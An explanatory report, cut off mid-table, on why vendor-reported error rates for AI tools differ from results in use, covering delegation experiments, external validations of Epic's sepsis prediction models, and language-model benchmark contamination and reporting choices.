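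The labels had no detectable effect on how often people delegated, even with six bad tools, when they should have turned delegation from a losing choice into a winning one. But people with labels did choose better tools, sending a smaller share of their decisions to bad ones in every market than people without labels did. Without labels, that share was close to the share of bad tools in the market, as it would be if people picked at random.

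This raised earnings by 36 coins per ten decisions when three tools were bad, or slightly more than one extra right answer. With six bad tools, the gain was 24 coins, which made up for most of the harm from doubling the number of bad tools. With nine, it was 8 coins, which could have been chance. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants found the labels harder to use when bad tools were common, or that the people who understood the labels best had stopped delegating. The gain also shrank partly because, when nine tools are bad, three of the four with high labels are bad too, so avoiding the low labels doesn't help much.

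Accuracy labels therefore helped people choose between tools, but not decide whether to use one at all. That decision requires comparing a tool's error rate with their own, which the labels did not give. The labels also did not increase the share of people who made the most profitable choice between relying on themselves and using the tools.

### Fully informed and still reluctant

Participants with full disclosure saw ratings that identified the one good tool in ten, which was right 90% of the time. They almost always avoided the bad tools when they delegated, and they got about three more answers right in every ten than people who saw only the tools' names. But they delegated only 58% of their decisions. By making the rest themselves, they lost an average of 147 of the 810 coins they could have expected from delegating everything.

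Dislike of risk, one of the explanations Erlei and colleagues mention, can't account for participants' choices if they believed the figures. Both options paid 30 coins for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and the tool offered the better chance. Cautious and bold people alike should therefore prefer the tool, unless they think they are right at least 90% of the time themselves. Overconfidence, doubts about the ratings and a wish to stay in control are all still possible explanations, and an experiment with 30 people in this group can't distinguish between them.

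The online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky gives some support to overconfidence as an explanation. Participants gave the AI's assessments too little weight, more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI. In that case, reporting the tool's error rate more accurately would leave most of the problem unsolved.

Agarwal and colleagues also worked out which of the AI's assessments to show people. Under the best policy they found, the AI decides the cases where it is confident, and people decide the uncertain ones after seeing its assessment. Nearly all of the benefit came from letting the AI decide the confident cases, and very little came from showing people its assessments of the others.

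### When quality falls without warning

A stated accuracy can also be true when someone reads it and become false later. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, studied how people respond when advice gets worse without warning. Their 131 participants sorted images into two categories, either judging pictures as real or fake or classifying abstract shapes by a hidden rule. They first worked alone, then repeated the task in a later session with advice from a supposed AI that the researchers had scripted.

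The AI's advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45%, for 24 images each, before returning to 90% for the last 72. Participants had heard only that the AI was very good at the task and would make some errors, though its true error rate reached about 55%.

Peters and Scharlau measured how well participants told the two categories apart, on a scale where 0 is guessing. Without advice, participants averaged 0.95. With advice, they reached 2.0 at first, fell to about 1.35 while the advice was bad, and returned to 2.0 when it recovered. Participants did not lastingly turn away from the advice after the bad period, and they did not learn to use it more selectively.

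Participants had some ability to tell good advice from bad. When the advice contradicted their answer from the first session, they followed it 74% of the time if it was right and about 35% of the time if it was wrong. Some of these switches may be ordinary changes of mind, because the sessions took place on different days. But users who follow about a third of the wrong advice that contradicts their own answers are only partly protected if a tool gets worse.

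Half the participants also received a warning to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI, but they followed wrong advice as often as the others and gained slightly less from right advice. The warned group did better in only one of the experiment's four versions, which tested two kinds of image, each in a laboratory and online. Lijo's AI reviewer responded in much the same way when its prompt called the reported error rate unverified. A general warning gives users no information about which cases to doubt or how often.

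### Evaluators who know that the model is usually right

Participants in these experiments had only seconds or minutes for each case, and most could not look anything up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave people much more time to check. They hired 106 freelancers to judge 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into the invented language Lojban.

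For each question, the freelancers first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and gave new estimates. After about 20 minutes of researching the question online, they gave their final estimates. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

After this research, the freelancers chose the right answer 74% of the time. They would have done about as well by accepting every answer from the model without reading further. The half who also received a list of research questions, written by the same model to help them check its answers, did no better, at 73%. For the twelve questions the model got wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

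Research also made the freelancers more confident in the model's wrong answers. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as a sign that it was right. That reasoning is sound up to a point. Suppose an evaluator is 75% sure that an answer is right, and her research would expose a wrong answer 40% of the time but never cast doubt on a right one. If she finds nothing against the answer, she should then be about 83% sure.

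But her average confidence in wrong answers should fall. In four wrong answers out of ten, she would find the mistake and her confidence would drop to zero. In the other six it would rise to 83%, so the average would be 50%, down from 75%. The average should fall whatever numbers we choose, as long as she weighs evidence correctly. The freelancers' average confidence rose, which suggests that they gave too much weight to whatever agreed with the model. There were only twelve wrong answers, so these particular questions may also have had unusually misleading material online.

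Recchia and colleagues told every participant that the model was usually right, so they can't tell how much of this came from the statement. The result still matters to employers who plan to rely on human checking, because an evaluator can spend 20 minutes on each answer, become more confident and catch no more errors than someone who just trusts the tool.

The same researchers had found something similar in a smaller experiment, where 192 people talked with an older model before answering difficult questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who consulted it were right only 69% of the time. When people also read the model's arguments for both possible answers, they were right 73% of the time, close enough to the model's 75% that the difference could be due to chance.

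### Carrying a belief from one task to the next

A general assistant's error rate differs for each kind of task, so a single stated rate would fit few of them well. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested what users do with their experience of one kind of task when they move to another.

The study's 240 participants used what looked like a single AI system for three tasks in random order. It was right 30% of the time when spotting grammatical errors, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. On each task, participants chose ten times whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the right answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

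Participants carried part of their estimate of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher their estimate was at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. A user who finished the picture questions believing the AI was right 90% of the time would therefore start the grammar task 15 to 20 points more optimistic than one who finished trip planning believing it was right 40% of the time. The AI's actual error rate in the grammar task was 70% for both users.

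Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because accuracy on one task was unrelated to accuracy on another, but the participants had no way of knowing that. Outside the experiment, a system that writes well may well be good at planning too, so someone who knows nothing else about it could reasonably carry over part of her opinion from one task to the other. Doing so is a mistake when the system's abilities are as uneven as those in Gans's model, where success on one task implies little about another.

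Within each task, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but too slowly. How fast they should have changed depended on how firmly they held their first opinions, so Biswas and colleagues asked each person what she would think of the AI if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Suppose her answers imply that she is 60% confident in the AI, and as sure of that as if she had already seen nine results. By Bayes' rule, one wrong answer should lower her confidence by 60/10, or 6 points, to 54%. Participants typically moved about half that far, which would put her at 57%.

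People who update at half speed eventually reach the right belief if they see enough results. Ten decisions per task are far too few, and someone who keeps moving between tasks may never see enough results from any one of them. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate also delegated to it more often.

### Experts with something to win

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied people with more skill and more reason to care. They recruited 23 experienced trivia players, who formed nine teams and competed in 24 live games alongside AI agents. Outside developers had built the 16 agents on several language models, and each agent answered between 30% and 80% of the questions correctly. The agents appeared under nicknames with no accuracy figures, so the teams had to judge them by their play.

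On some questions, an AI agent could answer for its team before any human had seen its answer, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. A team that distrusted its agent could mute it for the rest of the game. The agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would mute it. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have with the agents always active. On average, these eight gained 79% of what they could have with perfect foresight. Most muting decisions still came too late, after the agent had had the chance to lose points.

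On other questions, teams agreed on an answer before seeing suggestions from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation. Teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities and gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7%. When the humans and an agent disagreed, the agent's confidence score was barely better than chance at indicating who was right. Agreement could also mislead teams, which passed up one agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time when the other agent backed their wrong one.

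These players used their experience much better than the people in Erlei and colleagues' market did. Several differences could explain this. The players knew the subject, talked decisions over with teammates, and could watch the same agents through a whole game, whereas the market replaced all ten tools after each decision. The trivia games suggest that people can learn roughly how reliable a tool is when they see many of its results and know enough to judge them.

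### How far the results carry

Little was at stake in most of these experiments. Participants with full disclosure gave up an average of 147 coins, worth about 50 cents, over a session of about 25 minutes. Some may have been willing to lose that much for the pleasure of deciding for themselves. A hospital that turned down a much better tool would lose far more, and it would have committees, budget limits and lawyers as reasons to compare more carefully. Small payments are a weaker explanation for the freelancers, who spent about 20 minutes researching each question and still did no better than the model.

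Most participants were also laypeople working online, and some took part mainly for the money. Biswas and colleagues excluded 35 of 293 submissions for breaches such as trying to extract the answers from the experiment's software. A radiologist knows more about X-rays than a layperson knows about skin cancer, and has more reason to trust her own judgement. The 2019 and 2022 experiments also predate ChatGPT. People who now use AI every day may assume quite different error rates before they read any figure, so the effects may no longer be the same size.

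Several experiments used simulated tools with fixed accuracies, so researchers knew the true error rates exactly. However, these tools differed in accuracy more than real ones do. On a question with two possible answers, a tool that is right 15% of the time is far worse than a coin toss, and few vendors could sell one for long. Real tools' errors also tend to cluster in certain kinds of cases. Buyers would find it harder to spot a bad real tool from experience, but would also lose less by choosing one.

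Participants also got much better feedback than most users do. Those in the market and in the three-task experiment saw the right answer after every decision, yet their beliefs stayed wrong or moved too slowly. A doctor who sees a result only when she orders a biopsy has less to learn from, and her results are a biased sample. However, she may use the same software for years, while no participant made more than a few dozen decisions with the same tool under stable conditions.

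## Hospital validations: vendor figures against local results

A hospital can learn more about a tool than any of its doctors can, because its records hold every patient's score and outcome. In an *external validation*, researchers use such records to test a tool on patients from a different place or time than the developers' patients. They choose a definition of the condition, identify which patients had it, and compare this with the tool's scores. The difference between their result and the vendor's figure estimates the reporting gap, as long as both measure the same thing.

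For hospital prediction tools, the reported figure is usually the AUROC, the chance that the tool scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. One minus the AUROC is a kind of error rate, the share of such pairs that the tool ranks in the wrong order.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe, organ-damaging reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

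*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The AUROC was 0.63. Epic's figures imply that the model ranks 17% to 24% of pairs wrongly, but in Michigan it ranked 37% wrongly, a reporting gap of 13 to 20 points. Michigan Medicine had set the model to raise an alert at a score of 6, with these results:

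| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Only 12% of the alerts were correct, and the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Many of the correct alerts also gave doctors no new information. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 60% of the patients the model missed got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who got neither an alert nor prompt treatment. The model therefore caught about a fifth of the patients whom doctors were slow to treat, and it issued 38 alerts for each one it caught.

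### What counts as sepsis

Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used public health surveillance criteria, and accepted a billing code only if the patient also showed signs of inflammation and organ damage. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objects to Epic's approach because hospitals bill inconsistently and clinicians miss cases. But he also says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently.

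Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much the choice of definition alone can change a model's measured performance. They ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, and scored the same predictions against three standard definitions. The last column uses alert thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms.

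| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Grading US hospitals | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

A vendor could truthfully report any of these results. The definition with the highest AUROC does not have the most reliable alerts, partly because so few patients meet it.

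The definition may also explain much of the original dispute. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues that tested the first version of the model against diagnosis codes, which are closer to Epic's definition. That study found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

### Alerts that came after the doctors

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood tests and antibiotics, and those orders go into the patient's record. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotic orders among its inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor was already worried. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan. They kept the model and the patients the same and changed only which scores they counted:

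| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. An evaluation that counts every score therefore credits the model with many cases that doctors had already found.

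The 0.47 may understate the tool's accuracy. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours, whereas patients without sepsis stayed in hospital for a median of 86 hours, so many of them probably had far more time to reach a high score by chance. The earliest scores are also based on less information. But a hospital that wants an early warning has to rely on those scores, and the 0.87 is little guide to their accuracy.

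Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the model's first version in two county emergency departments. The median warning time was zero minutes, and 7.6% of alerts were correct.

The second version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, another blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

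### Which patients the test includes

Sepsis is easier to predict when most of the patients without it are obviously well. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of encounters were emergency department visits by people who then went home, and very few of them had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. The 0.89 would mislead a hospital that wants the model for its wards, even if the figure came from the hospital's own records.

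Hospitals also differ in how ill their patients are. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the model's first version at nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because very ill patients can look as if they have sepsis when they don't. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where 4% to 5% had it. These hospitals ran the same software, so no single reported figure could have been right for all of them.

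### The alert threshold

Epic's main reply to the 2021 study was about the threshold. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company as saying that a score of 6 suited a rapid-response team that wanted to cast a wide net, while a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses on the wards. The threshold can't explain the low AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed 67% of cases and would then have missed more. Michigan's threshold was also within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

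Epic made the opposite point about a later study that found the model's alerts were slow. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, the company said the study had used a threshold several points higher than most of its customers do. Both replies are reasonable, but a hospital can't get the fewest missed or late cases and the fewest false alarms from the same threshold.

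A hospital also cannot copy another hospital's threshold and expect the same error rates. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version at four US health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the threshold at 14 and another at 37.

In the same study, the share of correct alerts also depended on how they were counted. When each stay counted once and an alert was correct if the patient developed sepsis at any later point in the stay, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. When every score above the threshold counted separately and had to predict sepsis within four hours, only 2% to 4% were correct. A vendor can truthfully report the first range even though a nurse who responds to every alert will see a rate closer to the second.

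### Honest figures and convenient ones

Each of these causes can arise in good faith. Billing codes are easy to collect, patients' records normally include doctors' orders, and any developer has to start with a particular group of hospitals. Jenna Wiens, one of Kamran's co-authors, suggests in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that the model's data may have unintentionally captured doctors' suspicions.

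A vendor's incentives can still affect which figure it publishes. If an easy definition gives a high AUROC, the vendor has little commercial reason to look for a stricter one. A validation study can measure the resulting gap, but it can't show whether the vendor overlooked the stricter definition or avoided it.

How much of this information was hidden is also debatable. The Michigan researchers complained that hospitals were relying on confidential documents that no outside expert had reviewed. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that customers could see the model's formula, its accuracy measurements and information about its training. A customer could therefore have found out how Epic tested the model, but would still have had to run a study like Michigan's to learn how it performed on its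 own patients.

### Twenty-two studies of Epic's models

Epic also sells models that predict other events, such as whether a patient will deteriorate or miss an appointment. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, gathered 22 validation studies covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. They averaged the results for each model with at least two studies. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

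| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Average AUROC in outside studies | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 (0.75–0.84) | 0.79 (0.76–0.80) | 7 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 (0.73–0.74) | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 5 |
| Death within months or a year | 0.89 (0.89–0.90) | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) | 2 |

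Patel and colleagues conclude that the models for sepsis, readmission and death fell below the ranges Epic reported. The three shortfalls deserve different weight. The readmission shortfall is only 3 points, and the average includes a study of 467 outpatients on long-term antibiotics, for whom the model was barely better than guessing. At three hospitals in the Duke University system, the readmission model scored 0.72, 0.72 and 0.76, close to what Epic had reported. Two of the three studies of the mortality model covered only cancer patients. In the third, which covered older adults in general, the model scored 0.82, still well below Epic's 0.89.

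The shortfall for sepsis is large, but the total of 922,754 patients overstates the evidence for it. Nine of the eleven results come from the study of nine hospitals. The other two both come from Michigan Medicine, one from the 2021 study and one from Kamran and colleagues' study. Those two studies cover overlapping periods, so the average counts some hospital stays twice. The average also leaves out Cull and colleagues' study, which was more favourable. Even so, the best of the eleven results was 0.72, which is below Epic's range.

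The average is also a poor guide to what a single hospital should expect. Its confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70 describes uncertainty about the mean, but individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

### The newer version

Epic responded that most of these studies had tested its first-generation models. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson points to the newer sepsis model, which hospitals can adapt to their own patients, and to its independent validation at four health systems. That validation, by Wong and colleagues, analysed 227,091 encounters and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. Wong and Singh had both worked on the critical 2021 study, so they were unlikely to be looking for a result that would please Epic.

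On this measure, the reporting gap had nearly closed, partly because the product had changed. Epic built the first version on data from three health systems and sold the same model to everyone. All four health systems in the new study had trained the second version further on their own past patients. Local training makes a vendor's figure more likely to hold, because the model learns from the kind of patients it will later assess. The study can't show how well the second version works without this step.

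At the threshold that caught 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of the new model's alerts were false. The researchers followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if a standard blood count wasn't available yet. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. If we count those patients as missed, since the model gave no usable warning about them, it caught only 42% to 54% of cases.

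Wong and colleagues also ran the first version in the background on the same patients. The second version did better everywhere, but the first scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and its best result slightly exceeded the figure Epic originally reported. The study used the Sepsis-3 definition and included emergency patients who were never admitted, both of which may have raised the scores. The 0.63 from 2021 was therefore a fair measurement of the model in one hospital under one definition, but the same software can score differently in other settings.

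Epic's reply also leaves out the hospitals that have not switched to the second version. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 health care organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first, for which the older studies are still the relevant ones.

### Worse than advertised but still useful

A tool can fall short of its vendor's figures and still improve care. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined such a model in two emergency departments. When a child's score passed a threshold, an alert prompted the nurse to call a short team meeting. Once the researchers accounted for the threshold and the timing of alerts in practice, the model performed worse than the vendor had reported.

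Treatment nevertheless became faster. The average time to a first dose of fluids fell by 16.7 minutes (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 31.8). The average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance. The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), but this could easily have been chance.

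The researchers compared the periods before and after the hospital introduced the model, so other changes over those three years may have contributed. The share of visits recorded as sepsis also rose by about a fifth. If the alerts led doctors to diagnose milder cases, the death rate would fall even if no more children survived. The team meetings may also have helped on their own, and a hospital could hold them without buying the model.

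### Does accuracy always fall at a new site?

Duke University's health system developed a different model, Sepsis Watch, for its own patients. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025) tested it at four emergency departments run by Summa Health, a community health system. Over 205,005 encounters, its AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. A model can therefore keep a high AUROC at hospitals that had no part in its development. Epic's deterioration model also had nearly the same AUROC elsewhere (0.79) as in Epic's tests (0.80).

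This is an easier test than the one Epic's first sepsis model faced in Michigan, because emergency departments see many patients who clearly don't have sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found that Epic's second version also did best in emergency departments. Researchers from Duke took part in the validation, so it was external but not fully independent. Despite the high AUROC, only about 18% to 25% of the patients flagged by Sepsis Watch would have had sepsis, averaged over all levels of sensitivity.

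### When alerts change the answer

All these studies compare a tool's scores with patients' later outcomes, but in a hospital that uses the tool, its alerts can change those outcomes. Suppose a model raises 100 alerts, and 20 of those patients would go on to meet the definition of sepsis if nobody saw the alerts. If doctors respond with early treatment and prevent organ damage in 5 of the 20, the records will show only 15 correct alerts, and the model will appear less accurate than it was.

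The bias can also go the other way. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, researchers count an infection as suspected when doctors order a culture test and antibiotics. If the alerts lead doctors to order both for 10 more patients whose organs are failing for some other reason, the records will show 30 correct alerts instead of 20. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They found no noticeable change in sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which is reassuring, but two biases that cancelled out would produce the same result.

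Dutta and colleagues avoided both problems by running the model silently, so that no clinician saw its scores. But under this definition, even a silent test counts a patient with sepsis as healthy if doctors never test or treat them. If the model also misses that patient, the study records the miss as a correct negative result. This is a form of *verification bias*, in which people's decisions determine which cases have a known correct answer, and it can make both the doctors and the model look better than they are.

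### Old versions and missing studies

Validation takes so long that the result may describe software a hospital no longer uses. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and the Michigan study, by its own account the first independent validation, appeared in 2021. Epic released the second version in 2022, but the first validation of it across several health systems didn't appear until February 2026. Between those dates, a buyer had the vendor's figure for the new version and outside figures mainly for the old one.

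The published studies may also be unrepresentative. A bad result for a product used in hundreds of hospitals makes news, while a hospital whose software works as advertised may see no reason to publish. This would make the average gap look too large. Patel and colleagues worry instead that researchers are less likely to publish unfavourable results, or to report an AUROC for them, which would make the gap look too small. We can't tell from their data which effect is stronger.

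Most medical AI tools have few outside results to average. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, reviewed 275 publications and found that external validation was uncommon and that few studies addressed monitoring after deployment. Epic's models have been independently tested unusually often, largely because so many hospitals use them. A hospital that buys a less popular tool will often have only the vendor's figure until it checks the tool against its own records.

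## Language models: benchmark scores, stated confidence and results in use

A sepsis model makes one kind of prediction, so a hospital with good records can check it. A general-purpose language model may be used both to summarise contracts and to repair software, and its true error rate changes with the task. Users may get three kinds of report on its performance. Its developer publishes *benchmark* scores, which are results on fixed sets of test questions. A particular answer may include a stated level of confidence. When the model works as an agent, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, its output also ends with a report that the task is finished.

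### Equal on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into a single index of ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on this index in November 2026. Epoch also gave them tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the full standard on any task.

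A buyer who saw only the index would assume that both models had the same error rate. Any figure she chose would be off by at least 8.5 points for at least one of them.

A month earlier, by contrast, the older models Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% on Epoch's tasks, although Astra was slightly ahead on the index (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In that round, each of six models got one attempt at 11 tasks, with about as much background as a new employee would have and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the November round was similarly small, luck could account for part of the 17 points.

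The models' ranking can also change with the type of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing badly at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had the same weakness. It scored 166 on an earlier version of Epoch's index, compared with 164 for Fable 5.1, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives software scores of 164 for Astra and 167 for Fable. A company choosing between the two for programming would have done better to use the software scores than the overall ones.

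### How much of a task is 65%?

Epoch's graders score each task against a list of requirements, so a model that scored 65% met about two-thirds of them. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The error rate was therefore 35% when counted by requirements missed, and 100% when counted by tasks that Epoch would not have accepted as submitted.

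If a model meets each of a task's ten requirements 82% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten in only 14% of tasks. At 65% per requirement, the figure falls to about 1%. Real failures tend to cluster in the same tasks, so more tasks are free of faults than this calculation suggests, but the success rate per requirement can still be much higher than the rate for whole tasks.

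The 65% also leaves out some of the work that models do well. Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that job. The average covers tasks that models still fail, so it doesn't measure the share of a company's work that models could take over.

The Remote Labor Index avoids the problem of partial credit by counting whole projects. Human judges compare an agent's work on a real freelance job with a paid professional's, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% when the index began, so these figures go out of date quickly. They also cover fields such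 as architecture and animation, so they are weak evidence about an agent that only writes code.

### Leaked questions

If a benchmark's questions and answers appear online, a model may learn them in training. Suppose a model gets 70% of new questions right but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%, a reporting gap of 6 points. A model that gets 95% of new questions right gains only 1 point from the same leak. Leaks therefore raise weak models' scores more than strong models' scores, which makes the difference between them look smaller than it is.

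Using unpublished questions is the obvious protection against leaks. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research calculations from theoretical physicists, each with an answer that was hard to guess and, as far as they knew, not public. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 98% right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Some contributors had used AI tools while solving their own problems, so a leak is still possible.

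Astra still scored 92% without web access, and most other agents' scores also changed little. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Memorising the literature isn't cheating, because it also helps physicists who use the model, whereas a memorised test answer helps only on the test.

Testers can also look for leaks by changing the test. Epoch's researchers did this with Slay the Spire, a strategy game that is nearly a decade old and that models know well. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the hardest setting, and 35% in the sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart note that the sequel's hardest setting is easier, so familiarity with the original may still have helped, but Astra clearly doesn't depend on it.

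### Choosing what to report

A developer can run a test many times, each time honestly, and publish only the best result. If a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten runs will typically be about 4.6 points above the model's average.

The choice of set-up can matter much more. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* reports that the same model was near-perfect when it used a custom adapter, extra software between the model and the test. Both results can be true, and which one matters to a buyer depends on whether she will also get the adapter and whether anyone could build one for her work.

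Developers also choose which models to compare theirs with. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with an older OpenAI model, and OpenAI compared Astra mostly with Astra's predecessor. Neither company could test against the other's new model, because it did not exist yet when they ran their tests. When the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis later ran both, Fable 5.1 scored higher on the evaluator's two main indices, although OpenAI's charts showed Astra ahead on almost every other measure.

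### From a test score to a legal memo

Even a clean and complete benchmark result describes only how a model performed on the test. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, asks what else a buyer must show before applying the result to her own work. His main example is an Ontario employment-law group considering an AI tool for drafting memos. The developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for the tool's underlying model. The test gave the model the relevant texts with each question, but the tool has to find the law in a database, and lawyers check each memo before it leaves the firm.

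Reynolds compares a study with its intended use on five points: the system, the kinds of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. Here the test and the firm's work differ on nearly all of them. The firm would use a model with a database and human reviewers, on clients' requests, and it cares about faults in the finished memo. Calling both the test and the work "legal tasks" hides these differences.

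Combining a benchmark score with a second study may not give the error rate in use. Suppose a tool's model answers 90% of test questions correctly, and a separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in the tool's drafts. If the tool also overlooks a decisive precedent in 20% of requests, and the lawyers' procedure doesn't require them to look for missing cases, one memo in five is defective even though both studies are correct. Multiplying the 10% error rate by the 1% of invented citations that lawyers miss would predict only 1 bad memo in 1,000.

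Some vendors had advertised their legal research tools as free of *hallucinations*, or invented content, because the tools drew on trusted databases. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited by Reynolds, found that such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

A harder problem arises when the studies do cover the same systems and cases. Reviewers may be good at catching one system's mistakes and bad at catching another's. In this example with invented numbers, each system writes 100 drafts, and reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%:

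| | High benchmark score | Low benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 10 | 40 |
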